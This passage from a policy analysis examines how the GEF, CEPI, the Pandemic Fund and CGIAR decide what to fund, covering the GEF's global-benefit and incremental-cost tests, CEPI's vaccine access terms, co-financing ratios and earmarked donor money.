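The Multilateral Fund has had more success with incremental cost because a factory buys equipment and chemicals at known prices. Most GEF projects train people, change policies or protect habitats, and it's much harder to say what these would have cost without the global purpose. The timing of the GEF's calculations was a further problem. The evaluators compared the GEF with the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which asks applicants to set out their existing finance and the remaining gap before it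 decides on a grant, when the calculation can still change the decision.

The evaluators still wanted to keep the principle, however. They found that most projects had a clear global purpose, which staff had usually settled when they first outlined the project. The global benefits test worked reasonably well for deciding eligibility, even though the cost calculation did not determine the size of grants. The sample contained only projects that the GEF had approved, so it can't show how many worthwhile proposals the test kept out.

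The evaluators recommended dropping the formal assessment and its separate section, and the council agreed in December 2006 that the process added nothing to project quality. It approved simpler guidelines in June 2007. Applicants now explain what would happen without the GEF and what its money would change, show how the project fits the GEF's strategies, and identify other funding. The GEF's *Guidelines for Project Financing* define the starting point as existing and planned activities that others will fund, and let applicants estimate the global benefits that would be lost if the GEF did nothing. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office later concluded that incremental cost was appealing in theory but limiting in practice, partly because it leaves out what the GEF achieves by means other than money.

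### When local people bear the cost

Applying the global benefits test strictly can reduce the global benefits a project delivers. In 1996 the World Bank prepared a forest conservation project in Ghana and paid for an economic study of its costs. The study found that most of them would fall on local communities, which would lose access to the forest. According to the evaluators, the GEF secretariat asked the Bank to remove this analysis, and the Bank replaced it with one that placed the costs mainly on national institutions. People who lose their livelihood to a reserve have little reason to protect it, and the project later failed to achieve many of its conservation objectives. Leaving out the local communities' losses may not have been the only reason.

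Two later projects aimed to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by persuading people in Accra and Hanoi to use public transport. They included small improvements to pavements and traffic management, which the designers removed after council members objected that the benefits were local. But a bus service cuts emissions only if passengers can reach it. If the city would not have built the pavements itself, they were part of the extra cost of the global benefit, and the gain to pedestrians was no reason to refuse to pay for them.

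The mistake in both cases was to classify each cost by where it was incurred or who benefited immediately, instead of comparing the whole project with what would have happened otherwise. The evaluators asked the GEF to restore the part of its 1996 policy that allowed it to cover local costs necessary for a global benefit.

### A pilot that required global benefits from adaptation

Cutting emissions helps every country, but adaptation projects such as raising a river bank mainly help the people who live nearby. In 2001 the parties to the UN climate convention asked the GEF to fund pilot adaptation projects, and in 2003 the GEF created the Strategic Priority on Adaptation, a $50 million pilot.

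The money came from the GEF's main trust fund, so the clause in the Instrument applied. The GEF's *Report on the Completion of the Strategic Priority on Adaptation* (2008) gives coral reefs as an example of how a project could qualify. Protecting a reef from the effects of climate change reduces the loss of species and can also help people nearby. Projects concerned mainly with farming, drinking water, health or infrastructure needed money from other funds.

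Applicants had to pass what the GEF called a "double increment" test. They had to show what the project would add to ordinary development to produce a global benefit, and what further work climate change made necessary, with indicators for both. The ordinary project was often hard to distinguish from the adaptation work. Many early proposals were conservation or land management projects that agencies had relabelled as adaptation, although they dealt with every threat to the ecosystem except climate change. The GEF sent these back for changes before approving them.

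All 26 projects in the final portfolio identified global benefits, according to the GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of the GEF Strategic Priority for Adaptation* (2011). This suggests that projects could meet the global benefits requirement, but they looked much like the rest of the GEF's work, and 21 claimed benefits for biodiversity. In a shorter summary, the Office added that contributions to global benefits were often hard to measure, and that most of the measures would have been worthwhile even without climate change. The requirement seems to have steered applicants towards conservation, and perhaps away from what local people needed most.

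The amounts were also small compared with the projects they supported. The pilot supplied $48 million of the $777 million total, or about 6 per cent. In Tunisia it contributed $700,000 to a land and water project costing $76.4 million. The adaptation work was usually confined to a few places. The evaluators could say little about whether it had protected anyone, because only 11 projects had passed their midpoint and the effects of adaptation may take 15 years or more to appear.

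### The funds without a global test

In 2001 the parties to the climate convention also created two funds that do not require global benefits. The Least Developed Countries Fund serves the poorest countries, and the Special Climate Change Fund is open to developing countries more widely. The GEF runs both but keeps them separate from its main trust fund. They pay the additional cost of adaptation, meaning the amount climate change adds to a country's ordinary development spending. The Least Developed Countries Fund simplified this calculation with a sliding scale that allowed smaller projects to receive a larger share of their total cost. According to the GEF Evaluation Office, by June 2011 donors had provided $415 million for the Least Developed Countries Fund and $180 million for the Special Climate Change Fund, together about 12 times the size of the pilot.

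The Adaptation Fund, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, pays the full cost of adaptation projects, so a country does not have to work out what it would have built without climate change or find a co-funder. Most of the fund's board members come from developing countries, and approved national institutions can apply for money and manage it themselves. The GEF provides the secretariat, and the World Bank is trustee.

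Its original source of money, a levy on carbon credits, was also unusual. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent it cut, and rich countries could buy the credits to help meet their own targets. Most projects gave 2 per cent of their new credits to the Adaptation Fund, and the World Bank sold them on its behalf.

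This levy avoided the usual problem of persuading each government to contribute, since the money arrived whenever the market issued credits. But the fund's income depended on the price of credits. The wind farm's 2,000 credits were worth $40,000 at $20 each, but only $1,000 at 50 cents. Prices fell by roughly this much between 2008 and the end of 2012, as demand shrank and supply kept growing. The levy raised only about $200 million in its first decade, and the fund came to rely mainly on voluntary contributions. Governments have included a similar levy, of 5 per cent, in the carbon market under the Paris Agreement.

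### Kiribati under both tests

The adaptation programme in Kiribati, a country of low coral islands threatened by rising seas, received money under both kinds of rule. The GEF's pilot provided $2.07 million towards a phase that cost $6.87 million. This grant had to produce global benefits, so the islands' ecosystems were central to the case for it, and the GEF's 2008 report praised the programme for tackling climate change "to the benefit of its rich ecosystems". The Least Developed Countries Fund provided about $3 million for a later phase, which the World Bank approved in 2011. That phase aimed to protect freshwater supplies and coastal infrastructure, and it did not have to show benefits outside Kiribati.

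A hypothetical sea wall shows how much the rules matter. An ordinary wall would cost $1 million, and one high enough for rising seas would cost $1.3 million. The wall would protect a road and a clinic but would not benefit wildlife.

| Source of money | Deciding question | Possible grant |
|---|---|---|
| GEF adaptation pilot | Is there a global environmental benefit? | Nothing |
| Least Developed Countries Fund | How much does climate change add to the cost? | $300,000 |
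| Adaptation Fund | Is the project a response to climate change? | Up to $1.3 million |

Kiribati could improve its chances with the pilot by planting mangroves in front of the wall, because mangroves shelter fish and other species. The GEF could then help pay for the trees. Planting them might be sensible, but the government would have a reason to do it even if mangroves grew poorly there or the money would protect more people elsewhere. The Least Developed Countries Fund avoids this problem, but Kiribati must still find $1 million for the ordinary wall, and a grant for the extra height is useless without it. The Adaptation Fund avoids both problems, but it can pay for fewer projects with the same money and may cover some costs that the government could have met itself.

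### Whether a fund should insist on global benefits

The main argument for the global test is that money for global benefits is scarce. A government has its own reasons to protect a clinic or repair a water main, and development banks already lend for such work. Few governments will pay to save a species or reduce emissions for the sake of other countries. If a small fund accepts every worthwhile local project, it may become another aid budget and leave global benefits unfunded. The test also gives contributors a reason to pay, since they share in the result. The adaptation funds rely more on generosity, or on the argument that countries responsible for most past emissions should help those that suffer from them.

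The argument is weaker where local needs are also going unmet. Some of the poorest countries can't borrow enough to build a sea wall, and they did little to cause climate change. A rule that denies them funding because the wall protects only their own citizens excludes some of the people climate change harms most.

Measurement is another difficulty. The GEF's records show that staff could usually explain why a project mattered to the world, but could rarely put a reliable figure on its extra cost. A fund can require the explanation without attempting the estimate in every case. The pilot's evaluators also doubted that global benefits, development and adaptation could be clearly separated, and the GEF Evaluation Office described a "strong convergence" between them. A forest that can't survive a hotter climate will not store carbon for long, so any project meant to last should include some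 adaptation.

The test can also weaken a country's control of its project. The 2007 review found that international consultants or agency staff almost always carried out the assessment, while recipient governments mainly supplied data. One exception was the Brazilian state of São Paulo, where officials helped decide which parts of a forest restoration project the GEF should fund, because many of them had already worked on GEF projects. Experience and simpler rules can reduce the problem, but a new fund's first applicants will have neither unless the fund provides help.

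The record supports using global benefit as a test of eligibility more strongly than it supports a detailed calculation for every grant. A fund that adopts such a test should still pay for local measures that the global benefit depends on. Governments eventually set up separate funds for mainly local needs, which was probably better than requiring every local project, such as a sea wall, to produce a global benefit.

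### The ninth replenishment

In April 2026 donors pledged an initial $3.9 billion for the GEF's next four years, and GEF's *Four-year financing commitment supports accelerated action by developing countries* predicted further pledges by the end of May. The total was still $3.9 billion when the council met in June (GEF, 2026), about 26 per cent less than the $5.3 billion raised in the previous replenishment. Pressure on aid budgets, including from military spending, explains part of the fall. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *GEF-9 Replenishment Represents Renewed Confidence in Multilateralism* interpreted the outcome of the 18 months of negotiations more hopefully.

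The participants drew on the Eighth Overall Performance Study, the GEF's latest comprehensive evaluation, for their policy recommendations. The package they endorsed is meant to make the facility faster, simpler and more accountable. It directs 35 per cent of resources to the least developed countries and small island states and 20 per cent to Indigenous peoples and local communities. These shares can overlap, and the projects they fund must still produce global benefits. The GEF also hopes to use a quarter of its resources to attract private investment, which will again raise the question of which investments would have gone ahead without GEF money.

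The GEF reported that it had beaten several targets in the previous period. Its projects had cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2.3 billion tonnes, against a target of 1.9 billion, and improved cooperation over 59 shared water ecosystems, against a target of 40. The area of protected ocean reached 1.9 billion hectares, 19 times the target. This suggests that the target was much too low, or that the GEF is counting protection for which others were largely responsible.

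Adaptation still has its own budget. At the June meetings, the council approved $144.3 million from the main trust fund for 16 projects and programmes. The council of the Least Developed Countries Fund and the Special Climate Change Fund approved $67.7 million for eight adaptation projects. Two of those eight also received money from the main trust fund, so their designers had to satisfy both sets of rules.

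## CEPI and the Pandemic Fund

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Pandemic Fund both try to stop outbreaks from spreading around the world, but their conditions on who must benefit are almost opposite. CEPI pays companies and universities anywhere to develop vaccines, on condition that people in every country can use them. The Pandemic Fund pays for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers in individual low- and middle-income countries, because an outbreak that one country misses can reach all the others. It has to show that these local benefits also protect people elsewhere.

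### How CEPI chooses vaccines

The governments of Norway and India founded CEPI at Davos in 2017 with the Gates Foundation, the medical charity Wellcome and the World Economic Forum. More than 30 governments have since contributed. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 had shown why such a fund might be useful. Scientists had developed promising Ebola vaccines years earlier, but companies had little reason to pay for large trials, because outbreaks were rare and the patients were poor.

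CEPI's board has twelve voting members. Four represent its funders and eight are independent, with experience in fields such as vaccine manufacturing, science and public health. Funders therefore hold a third of the voting seats, compared with half the seats on the ozone fund's committee. They keep some control through a separate Investors Council, which must approve any single investment above $100 million. A Scientific Advisory Committee of outside experts advises on which diseases and vaccines to support, but the board decides.

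For each disease, CEPI usually backs several competing candidate vaccines and divides the contracts into stages, so it can stop paying for one that performs badly. If each candidate had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, funding five would give a 67 per cent chance of at least one vaccine (1 − 0.8⁵). Candidates that use the same technology are likely to fail for the same reason, so CEPI also tries to spread its money across technologies.

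### The 2018 change to the access policy

In its strategy for 2027 to 2031, CEPI (2026) describes its mission as making vaccines "accessible to all people in need". It pursues this mainly through conditions in its research contracts.

CEPI's board adopted its first access policy in February 2017. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, had a seat on the board and helped write the policy. According to MSF (2019), it contained clear commitments on affordable prices, transparency and the management of intellectual property. In December 2018, after MSF's seat had ended, the board replaced the policy with a more flexible version. CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines* reports that MSF called the change "an alarming step backwards" and said the board had dropped enforceable terms because vaccine companies disliked them.

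MSF (2019) took its objections to the board in an open letter that March. CEPI replied that its commitment had not changed, but that the earlier policy was too prescriptive and had discouraged potential partners, according to KFF's *MSF, CEPI Exchange Comments Regarding Access To CEPI-Supported Vaccines*. The board stood by the new version, and an MSF adviser complained that its two-page response contained "zero detail", according to Devex's *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens*. CEPI's leaders later described the changes at greater length in *Finding equipoise* (Huneycutt, Lurie and colleagues, 2020), published in the journal *Vaccine*.

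Both sides had a reasonable case. An access condition won't get anyone vaccinated if no capable company accepts it. But if CEPI settles access separately in each confidential negotiation, outsiders can't easily tell how much it has conceded, and a company with other offers can hold out for weaker terms. After MSF left, nobody on the board represented patients' groups or charities, while the vaccine industry was still represented.

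### What CEPI writes into its contracts

The current policy defines access as getting vaccines first to the people who need them to end an outbreak, whether or not they can pay. In 2021 CEPI commissioned Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute to examine how well its COVID-19 contracts did this. The resulting review, published by CEPI (2022), covered 28 agreements with 17 partners and describes several kinds of term:

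- **Price.** Under cost-plus pricing, the developer charges the cost of production and a modest margin. Under tiered pricing, richer countries pay more.
- **Supply.** CEPI can claim some of the doses as the factory produces them. For some diseases it also pays for a stockpile of experimental vaccine, which is free to use in an outbreak.
- **A public health licence.** If the developer can't or won't supply the vaccine where people need it, CEPI can pass the technology to another manufacturer.
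- **Openness.** Developers must publish their results and share data.
- **Commercial benefits.** CEPI may receive a share of the income if a vaccine turns out to be profitable.

The terms protect against different failures. If a vaccine costs $4 a dose to make, a cost-plus term with a 20 per cent margin fixes the price at $4.80. This does not help a poor country if the developer has already sold the next year's output to richer ones. The poor country would need a claim on supply or a second manufacturer.

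The reviewers found that CEPI got its best access terms from universities and from smaller, newer companies. These partners probably needed the money more than large companies, which could turn to governments that were offering bigger sums and often wanted the first doses in return. CEPI also had very little time to negotiate. The reviewers recommended closer monitoring of access promises, standard clauses for subcontractors and a civil society seat on the committee that oversees access. According to Devex's *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives*, Sam Halabi, who led the review, said that CEPI's own staff had also suggested the seat.

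### COVID-19

CEPI signed a contract with Moderna on 23 January 2020, a week before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency. It made small early grants, then paid much more for large trials and factory capacity. Its four best-known investments had very different results.

| Developer | CEPI's commitment by the end of 2020 | First authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | About $1 million | December 2020 |
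| Oxford University and AstraZeneca | Up to $384 million | December 2020 |
| Novavax | Up to $388 million | November 2021 |
| Clover Biopharmaceuticals | Up to $328 million | December 2022 |

Other candidates failed. The University of Queensland abandoned its vaccine in December 2020 because it caused false positive results in HIV tests, and CureVac withdrew its first vaccine after a large trial showed only modest protection. A fund that backs rival candidates should expect some to fail. However, two of the vaccines that received the most CEPI funding also arrived too late for the worst of the pandemic, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, developed without CEPI's money, was among the most widely used.

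CEPI, WHO and the vaccine finance organisation Gavi set up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines jointly and share them between countries. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine was CEPI's clearest success. By mid-November 2021 AstraZeneca and its partners had supplied two billion doses, about two-thirds of them to low- and lower-middle-income countries, according to CEPI's review. COVAX delivered just over 175 million doses, less than 9 per cent of the total. Many of the other doses probably stayed in India, where the Serum Institute made the vaccine under licence. Licensing a very large manufacturer in a lower-middle-income country may therefore have done more for access than COVAX did.

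About 67 countries, mostly in Africa and the Middle East, had reported no vaccinations by mid-March 2021, according to *COVID-19 and Global Distributive Justice*. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022.

CEPI's contracts could do little about the main causes. CEPI could generally claim only the output that its own money had paid for. With Moderna, that was a tiny part of the total, since CEPI had paid about $1 million and the US government had committed up to $955 million by July 2020. Rich countries also bought doses in advance, before COVAX had much money to spend. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government, which was not bound by contracts with the manufacturer COVAX relied on most, restricted that company's exports.

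The pandemic did not settle the argument of 2018. Small developers accepted demanding terms, which suggests CEPI could have asked for more in some cases, but stricter rules might have ended negotiations with the largest companies. An access condition is strongest when the fund is one of the few sources of money and negotiates it before anyone knows whether the product will work.

### How the Pandemic Fund chooses projects

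In June 2021 an independent panel reporting to the G20 group of large economies estimated that low- and middle-income countries needed about $10 billion more a year in international funding to prepare for pandemics. Contributors created the Pandemic Fund in September 2022, under Indonesia's G20 presidency. The World Bank is its trustee and hosts its secretariat.

The Pandemic Fund's board has 21 votes: nine for contributor governments, nine for recipient governments (which the fund calls co-investors), two for civil society and one for foundations. Most seats represent a group of countries. For example, Bangladesh's health minister took over the South-East Asian recipients' seat in 2024, according to the *Minutes of the 12th Meeting of the Governing Board* (2025).

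A government must apply to the Pandemic Fund with at least one approved implementing body, such as the World Bank, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) or the UN children's agency, UNICEF. The Technical Advisory Panel, made up of experts, scores the proposals and recommends the best to the board, which chooses among them. According to the minutes of its June meeting, the board wanted the third round to have a balance between regions, priority for poorer countries and a wider range of implementing bodies (Pandemic Fund, 2025). If proposals were otherwise equal, it favoured those that would attract more money from elsewhere.

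The trustee pays the implementing body, which supports the country's work and can charge a fee of up to 7 per cent. Some of these bodies told the board in 2025 that this might not cover their costs. Even so, FAO takes part in 17 of the 20 projects in the third round, and the World Bank in 12 (Pandemic Fund, 2026). This arrangement creates conflicts of interest that an independent scoring panel only partly removes. The World Bank has the overlapping roles common in such funds. WHO has led work on the measure of which countries need help most, alongside several bodies that may be paid to help those countries, although the panel checked the method.

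### Three rounds of grants

The fund has awarded almost $1.4 billion in three rounds.

| Round | Grants | Projects | Other money expected | Other money per grant dollar | Months from call to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2023) | $338 million | 19 | About $2 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Second (2024) | $547 million | 28 | $4 billion | 7.3 | 10 |
| Third (2025) | $500 million | 20 | $4.1 billion | 8.1 | 11 |

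Most applicants were unsuccessful. In the first round, 133 countries took part in 179 applications requesting more than $2.5 billion in total. In the third, countries submitted 98 proposals worth $1.9 billion by June 2025. The board chose 17 of these, worth $380 million, and added three projects run by regional organisations. It barred the 39 countries that had already won single-country grants from applying for another, though they could still join a multi-country proposal (Pandemic Fund's *Guidance Note for Applicants on the Third Call for Proposals* (2025)). Preparing proposals that mostly fail strains health ministries with few staff, and the implementing bodies reported "application fatigue".

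Countries cannot start spending as soon as the board approves funding. The board approved the third round in November 2025, but settling the final allocations took until February 2026, and each implementing body then had to complete its own procedures. In June 2025, nearly two years after the first awards, the implementing bodies told the board that projects were gaining momentum but that some still had difficulties.

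Emergencies have forced the fund to move faster. In September 2024 it approved $129 million for ten African countries affected by mpox, about five weeks after WHO declared an emergency. Board members later acknowledged problems with how quickly countries could use the money, and approved emergency procedures that give members one week to object to a proposal. A member that represents several countries may struggle to consult them all in that time. After Ebola spread in Central and Eastern Africa, WHO declared an emergency in May 2026. The board used the new procedures to make up to $220.6 million available, allAfrica (2026) reported on 2 June.

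The Pandemic Fund hired the Boston Consulting Group to review its first year, and the review ran for seven weeks in September and October 2023. The consultants interviewed more than 150 people and received over 140 survey responses. The summary of the fund's *Stocktaking Review* (2023) reports that they found excellent proposals and strong demand, but advised the fund to guard against conflicts of interest and make its priorities clearer. They also asked how the fund could ensure that its grants paid for work that would not have happened without them. The review ended a few months after the first awards, so it could assess how the fund made decisions but not what the projects achieved.

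### Co-financing

The fund expects "co-investment" from the recipient country's own budget and "co-financing" from international partners, often the implementing bodies. In the third round, co-investment was worth $1.56 billion and co-financing $2.5 billion.

A laboratory brings local benefits too, which is a good reason to ask the recipient to pay. A government that has put in its own money is also more likely to keep the laboratory running after the grant ends.

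The Pandemic Fund's co-financing totals are a poor guide to its influence. Suppose a country has already arranged a $100 million World Bank loan for its health service, then wins a $20 million grant for surveillance. If it lists the whole loan as co-financing, the grant appears to have raised five dollars for every dollar awarded, even though it raised none. The same problem affected the GEF's figures. The Pandemic Fund's ratio has risen in each round, which may mean that its grants now attract more money or that applicants have learned what to count. Applicants have an incentive to count generously because the board favours higher ratios when proposals are otherwise equal. The "$11.5B portfolio" announced at the fund's 19th board meeting (Rwanda Biomedical Centre's *Co-Chair of the Pandemic Fund Board, chaired its 19th meeting*) is about eight times the amount the fund itself has awarded.

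### Reaching the countries with the weakest defences

Preparedness is partly a weakest-link good, so the countries with the poorest laboratories should be among the first to receive funding. An open competition instead tends to favour governments that can write a strong proposal, work well with international agencies and find money of their own.

After three rounds, the Pandemic Fund had given nothing to some high-risk countries, including Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, Haiti, Mali, Niger, Nigeria and Sudan, according to its *Announcement* (2025). War or political instability affects many of them, which makes projects harder to design and run. Mexico and Türkiye each won about $25 million in the third round, as much as Malawi or Somalia. An outbreak in Mexico or Türkiye might spread further, because they are large countries with many travellers, but a grant is less likely to change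 what they do, because both could afford far more from their own budgets.

In November 2025 the Pandemic Fund's board adopted the new measure of risk and need and agreed to set aside money for 15 countries that had not yet received support. According to fundsforNGOs, they can apply between 1 April 2026 and 31 March 2027 instead of competing under a single deadline. Board members also thought these countries should have to contribute less of their own money. These changes fit the fund's purpose better than the first three rounds did. They will also test whether the fund can work in countries where ministries have few staff and some areas may be unsafe.

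### Whether national capacity protects other countries

The Pandemic Fund relies on the general claim that better surveillance, laboratories and staff in one country make others safer. Health workers may stop an outbreak before it crosses a border, or identify a new disease early enough for other countries to prepare. The fund does not have to calculate a separate global benefit for each project, as the GEF once tried to do.

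Ethiopia offers some support for the first. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Strengthens Pandemic Preparedness, Health Security, Minister Says*, the country's health minister told the fund's board in 2026 that a $50 million grant had helped to raise Ethiopia's score for health emergency capacity from 62 to 70. She also said the stronger system had helped to contain an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. If so, neighbouring countries gained too. But she was asking the board for more money, and Ethiopia might have contained the outbreak without the grant.

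The 2026 Ebola epidemic, caused by the Bundibugyo virus, is a harder test. By 20 September, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 7,733 confirmed cases and 3,732 confirmed deaths, according to The Standard's *Ebola watch*. Uganda also had cases but ended transmission, which its foreign minister attributed to political leadership, a prepared health system, public trust and cooperation with neighbours (allAfrica's *G20+ Mobilises U.S.$2.9 Billion for Ebola Response* (2026)). This supports the idea that national capacity limits the spread of disease, but we can infer little from it about the fund's contribution, because Uganda was still on the fund's list of unsupported countries in November 2025. Money was also only one factor, since Uganda had gained experience from many earlier Ebola outbreaks.

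Scores for national capacity can also mislead. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best-prepared country, yet more than a million Americans died of COVID-19. Such comparisons are rough, because death counts also depend on the age of the population and on how completely a country records deaths, but they do show that a well-equipped country can still respond badly.

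Early warning depends on governments sharing what their laboratories find, but a country can suffer for sharing. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 within days of identifying it in November 2021, and many countries promptly banned flights from southern Africa. A fund can pay for sequencing machines, but other countries' reactions will affect how quickly the next government reports its findings.

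The claim is therefore plausible, and strongest for diseases that health workers can contain locally. It is weaker for a virus that spreads as easily as COVID-19, where local capacity may only slow the spread. Slowing it is valuable mainly if somebody can use the extra time to produce a vaccine. The Bundibugyo epidemic began without a licensed vaccine, although scientists had known about the virus since 2007. There was still none when CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* appeared in September 2026, and CEPI was supporting five candidates in the middle of the epidemic.

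CEPI in turn needs local capacity, because it can test a vaccine against a rare disease only where there are patients. In October 2026 it announced up to $8.2 million more for clinical trial sites in West Africa that would stay ready between outbreaks (allAfrica, *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities*, 2026). These sites will benefit their host countries, but CEPI can justify the cost because they will help test vaccines for everyone.

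### The latest pledges

Neither fund can rely on governments to pay in advance for emergencies that may not happen. In 2022, while COVID-19 was still spreading, CEPI asked for $3.5 billion for its next five years and raised just over $1.5 billion at its main pledging event, according to Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*. Some contributors promised more later.

CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031 would cost $3.6 billion. It already had $1.1 billion, partly carried over from earlier grants, and set out to raise the other $2.5 billion (Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats including AI-enabled risks*). In May 2026 the European Union committed €73.7 million and Singapore pledged $12 million (CEPI, 2026). In September Norway promised $106 million and the United Kingdom up to $134 million, and Ethiopia said it would continue its support (CEPI, 2026). Together these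 pledges cover roughly an eighth of the $2.5 billion.

The Pandemic Fund began a campaign to raise another $2 billion in 2024, and contributors pledged just under half of that in the first few months. By June 2025 it had signed agreements for $2.246 billion since its creation, including $391 million in the previous few months, and had $977.5 million available for future grants. The third round used about half of this, and the Ebola response could take another $220.6 million. That would leave around $257 million, plus any new contributions, for the 15 countries that have been waiting since the first round.

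Governments pledged money much faster once people were dying. By late September 2026, they and other donors had promised nearly $3 billion for the Ebola response, more than twice what the Pandemic Fund had awarded in its three regular rounds combined. The head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said that only $700 million to $800 million of the promised money was new.

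## CGIAR, the pooled fund for agricultural research

CGIAR pays for research on crops, livestock and fish that helps farmers in developing countries. The World Bank and two UN agencies founded it in 1971, as the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, to support four research centres that the Ford and Rockefeller foundations had started. It now has 15 centres, including the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines and the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) in Mexico. Their combined budget was about $1 billion in 2024, less than 1 per cent of world spending on agricultural research, according to *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (Fowler and Coffey, 2026). Donors can put money into a common pool or earmark it for particular uses, and most of the money is now earmarked.

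### Research for many countries or for one

CGIAR expects its centres to produce international public goods, meaning results that people in many countries can use. Jefferson's *When Public Goods Go Private* describes how the centres at first gave farmers new varieties for free, with help from national research systems, and considered private ownership contrary to their mission. But by 2020 some centres regularly sought patents or similar rights over their inventions, while others rarely did.

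Companies neglect research on crops grown mainly by poor farmers, and a single government has little reason to pay for research that its neighbours will also use. Money that a centre spends on one country's farm advice service does not fund this neglected research.

People on the other side of the argument point out that a new variety is no use to a farmer if it can't cope with the local soil and pests, or if nobody likes eating it. The poorest countries often have few plant breeders to adapt it. At a CGIAR conference in Nairobi in April 2025, one speaker called for priority for "localized adaptations of proven technologies", according to Global Issues' *Reflections on CGIAR's Week-Long Discussions on Food System Science* (2025). The dispute goes back at least to the independent review of CGIAR in 2008, whose panel commissioned Sagasti and Timmer to write a separate study of international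 public goods.

The rice variety Swarna-Sub1 shows how hard it is to draw the line. Most rice plants die after a week or so under water because they use up their energy growing towards the surface. A traditional variety from eastern India carries a gene, SUB1A, that stops the plant growing while it is submerged, so it can survive for about two weeks. Scientists at IRRI and the University of California identified the gene, and IRRI's breeders crossed it into Swarna, which millions of Indian farmers already grew. Manzoor Dar and colleagues reported in 2013 that, in a field experiment in Odisha, Swarna-Sub1 yielded about 45 per cent more than Swarna after ten days of flooding.

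| Step | Who can use the result |
|---|---|
| Conserving the traditional variety | Any rice breeder |
| Finding the gene and a DNA test for it | Any rice breeder |
| Crossing the gene into Swarna | Farmers in India, Bangladesh and Nepal |
| Crossing it into BR11, a Bangladeshi variety | Mainly farmers in Bangladesh |
| Testing, approving and multiplying seed in Odisha | Farmers in Odisha |

The first two steps are clearly international public goods, the last is clearly local, and the crossing work falls in between. Without the crosses, the gene would have stayed in a low-yielding plant that few farmers wanted, but each cross served only the places where people grew that variety. A fund could reasonably pay for the first few crosses, which proved that the method worked, and then expect countries with capable breeders to do their own. Bangladesh has a strong national rice institute, but many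 African countries do not, so the same cross might deserve international money in one country and not in another.

### Three windows and a side door

A donor can support CGIAR in four ways. The first three go through the CGIAR Trust Fund, for which the World Bank is trustee, and CGIAR calls them windows:

- Window 1 is fully pooled. The System Council, made up mainly of funders, decides how to spend it.
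- Window 2 lets a donor assign its money to a programme that the Council has already approved.
- Window 3 lets a donor agree on a project with a particular centre. The project has to fit CGIAR's strategy.
- Bilateral grants go straight from the donor to a centre, without passing through the Trust Fund.

Suppose a government wants to spend $10 million on drought-tolerant maize in Kenya. CGIAR first takes 2 per cent for its central costs, which leaves $9.8 million. If the government gives through Window 1, the Council may spend the money on storing rice seed in the Philippines. If it gives through Window 2, it can choose the breeding programme, but the programme's managers choose the crops and countries. If it gives through Window 3 or a bilateral grant, it can agree with CIMMYT that the money will go only to Kenyan maize.

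CGIAR closed Window 2 during a recent reform and reopened it in 2025. In between, donors could still designate Window 1 money for particular programmes, so the figures for those years combine the two. CGIAR's financial report for 2023 gives these contributions to the Trust Fund:

| Year | Windows 1 and 2 ($ million) | Window 3 ($ million) | Share of Windows 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 252 | 44% |
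| 2020 | 189 | 248 | 43% |
| 2021 | 190 | 230 | 45% |
| 2022 | 281 | 314 | 47% |
| 2023 | 323 | 244 | 57% |

These figures leave out bilateral grants, which supplied 37 per cent of CGIAR's total revenue of $870 million in 2023. Window 1 supplied 35 per cent and Window 3 supplied 24 per cent. The pooled share was therefore much lower than it appears in the table. Donors had also designated more than two-fifths of the $323 million.

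In its approved budget for 2026, CGIAR (2025) expects $104.1 million through Window 1 and $92.5 million through Window 2. It also expects its 2 per cent charge on Window 3 and bilateral money to raise $9.7 million, which implies about $485 million of such contributions. On that basis, the fully pooled money in Window 1 is only about 15 per cent of donor contributions.

### What earmarking did to priorities

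In CGIAR's early years, donors mostly gave centres money to spend as they chose. The World Bank's evaluation department reported in 2003 that money restricted to particular uses had grown from about a third of funding in the early 1990s to more than half by 2002. Over roughly the same period, real spending on research to raise yields fell, while work on policy and the environment grew. The evaluators thought CGIAR was moving away from what it did best. Donors' preferences were probably not the only cause, since centres seeking money also had reason to propose fashionable work.

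After the 2008 review, donors created the Trust Fund and its windows and reorganised the research into programmes that several centres ran together. A further reform, One CGIAR, began about ten years later and aimed to bring the centres under common management. According to CGIAR's summary of a System Council meeting, members hoped that donors would pool more money in return. Donors did so for a time, and pooled contributions rose by 71 per cent between 2020 and 2023. Germany made its first sizeable contribution to the general pool, and Denmark returned as a donor.

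Pooled money also allows CGIAR to correct for earmarking. A December 2025 paper for the Council (CGIAR, 2025) explains how managers divided the money for 2026. They first counted the Window 2 contributions to each programme. Then they used Window 1 to keep a few shared services running and to fund, at an agreed level, the genebanks, which store seeds of thousands of crop varieties. They divided the rest according to how much each programme might achieve by 2040, but no programme could receive less than 60 per cent of its 2025 budget.

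| Programme | Window 2 ($ million) | Window 1 ($ million) | Change in total from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genebanks | 6.5 | 20.0 | None |
| Crop breeding | 13.1 | 8.5 | −40% |
| Climate action | 12.2 | 3.8 | +26% |
| Animal and aquatic foods | 1.6 | 10.3 | −40% |
| Diets and nutrition | 10.0 | 1.4 | −25% |

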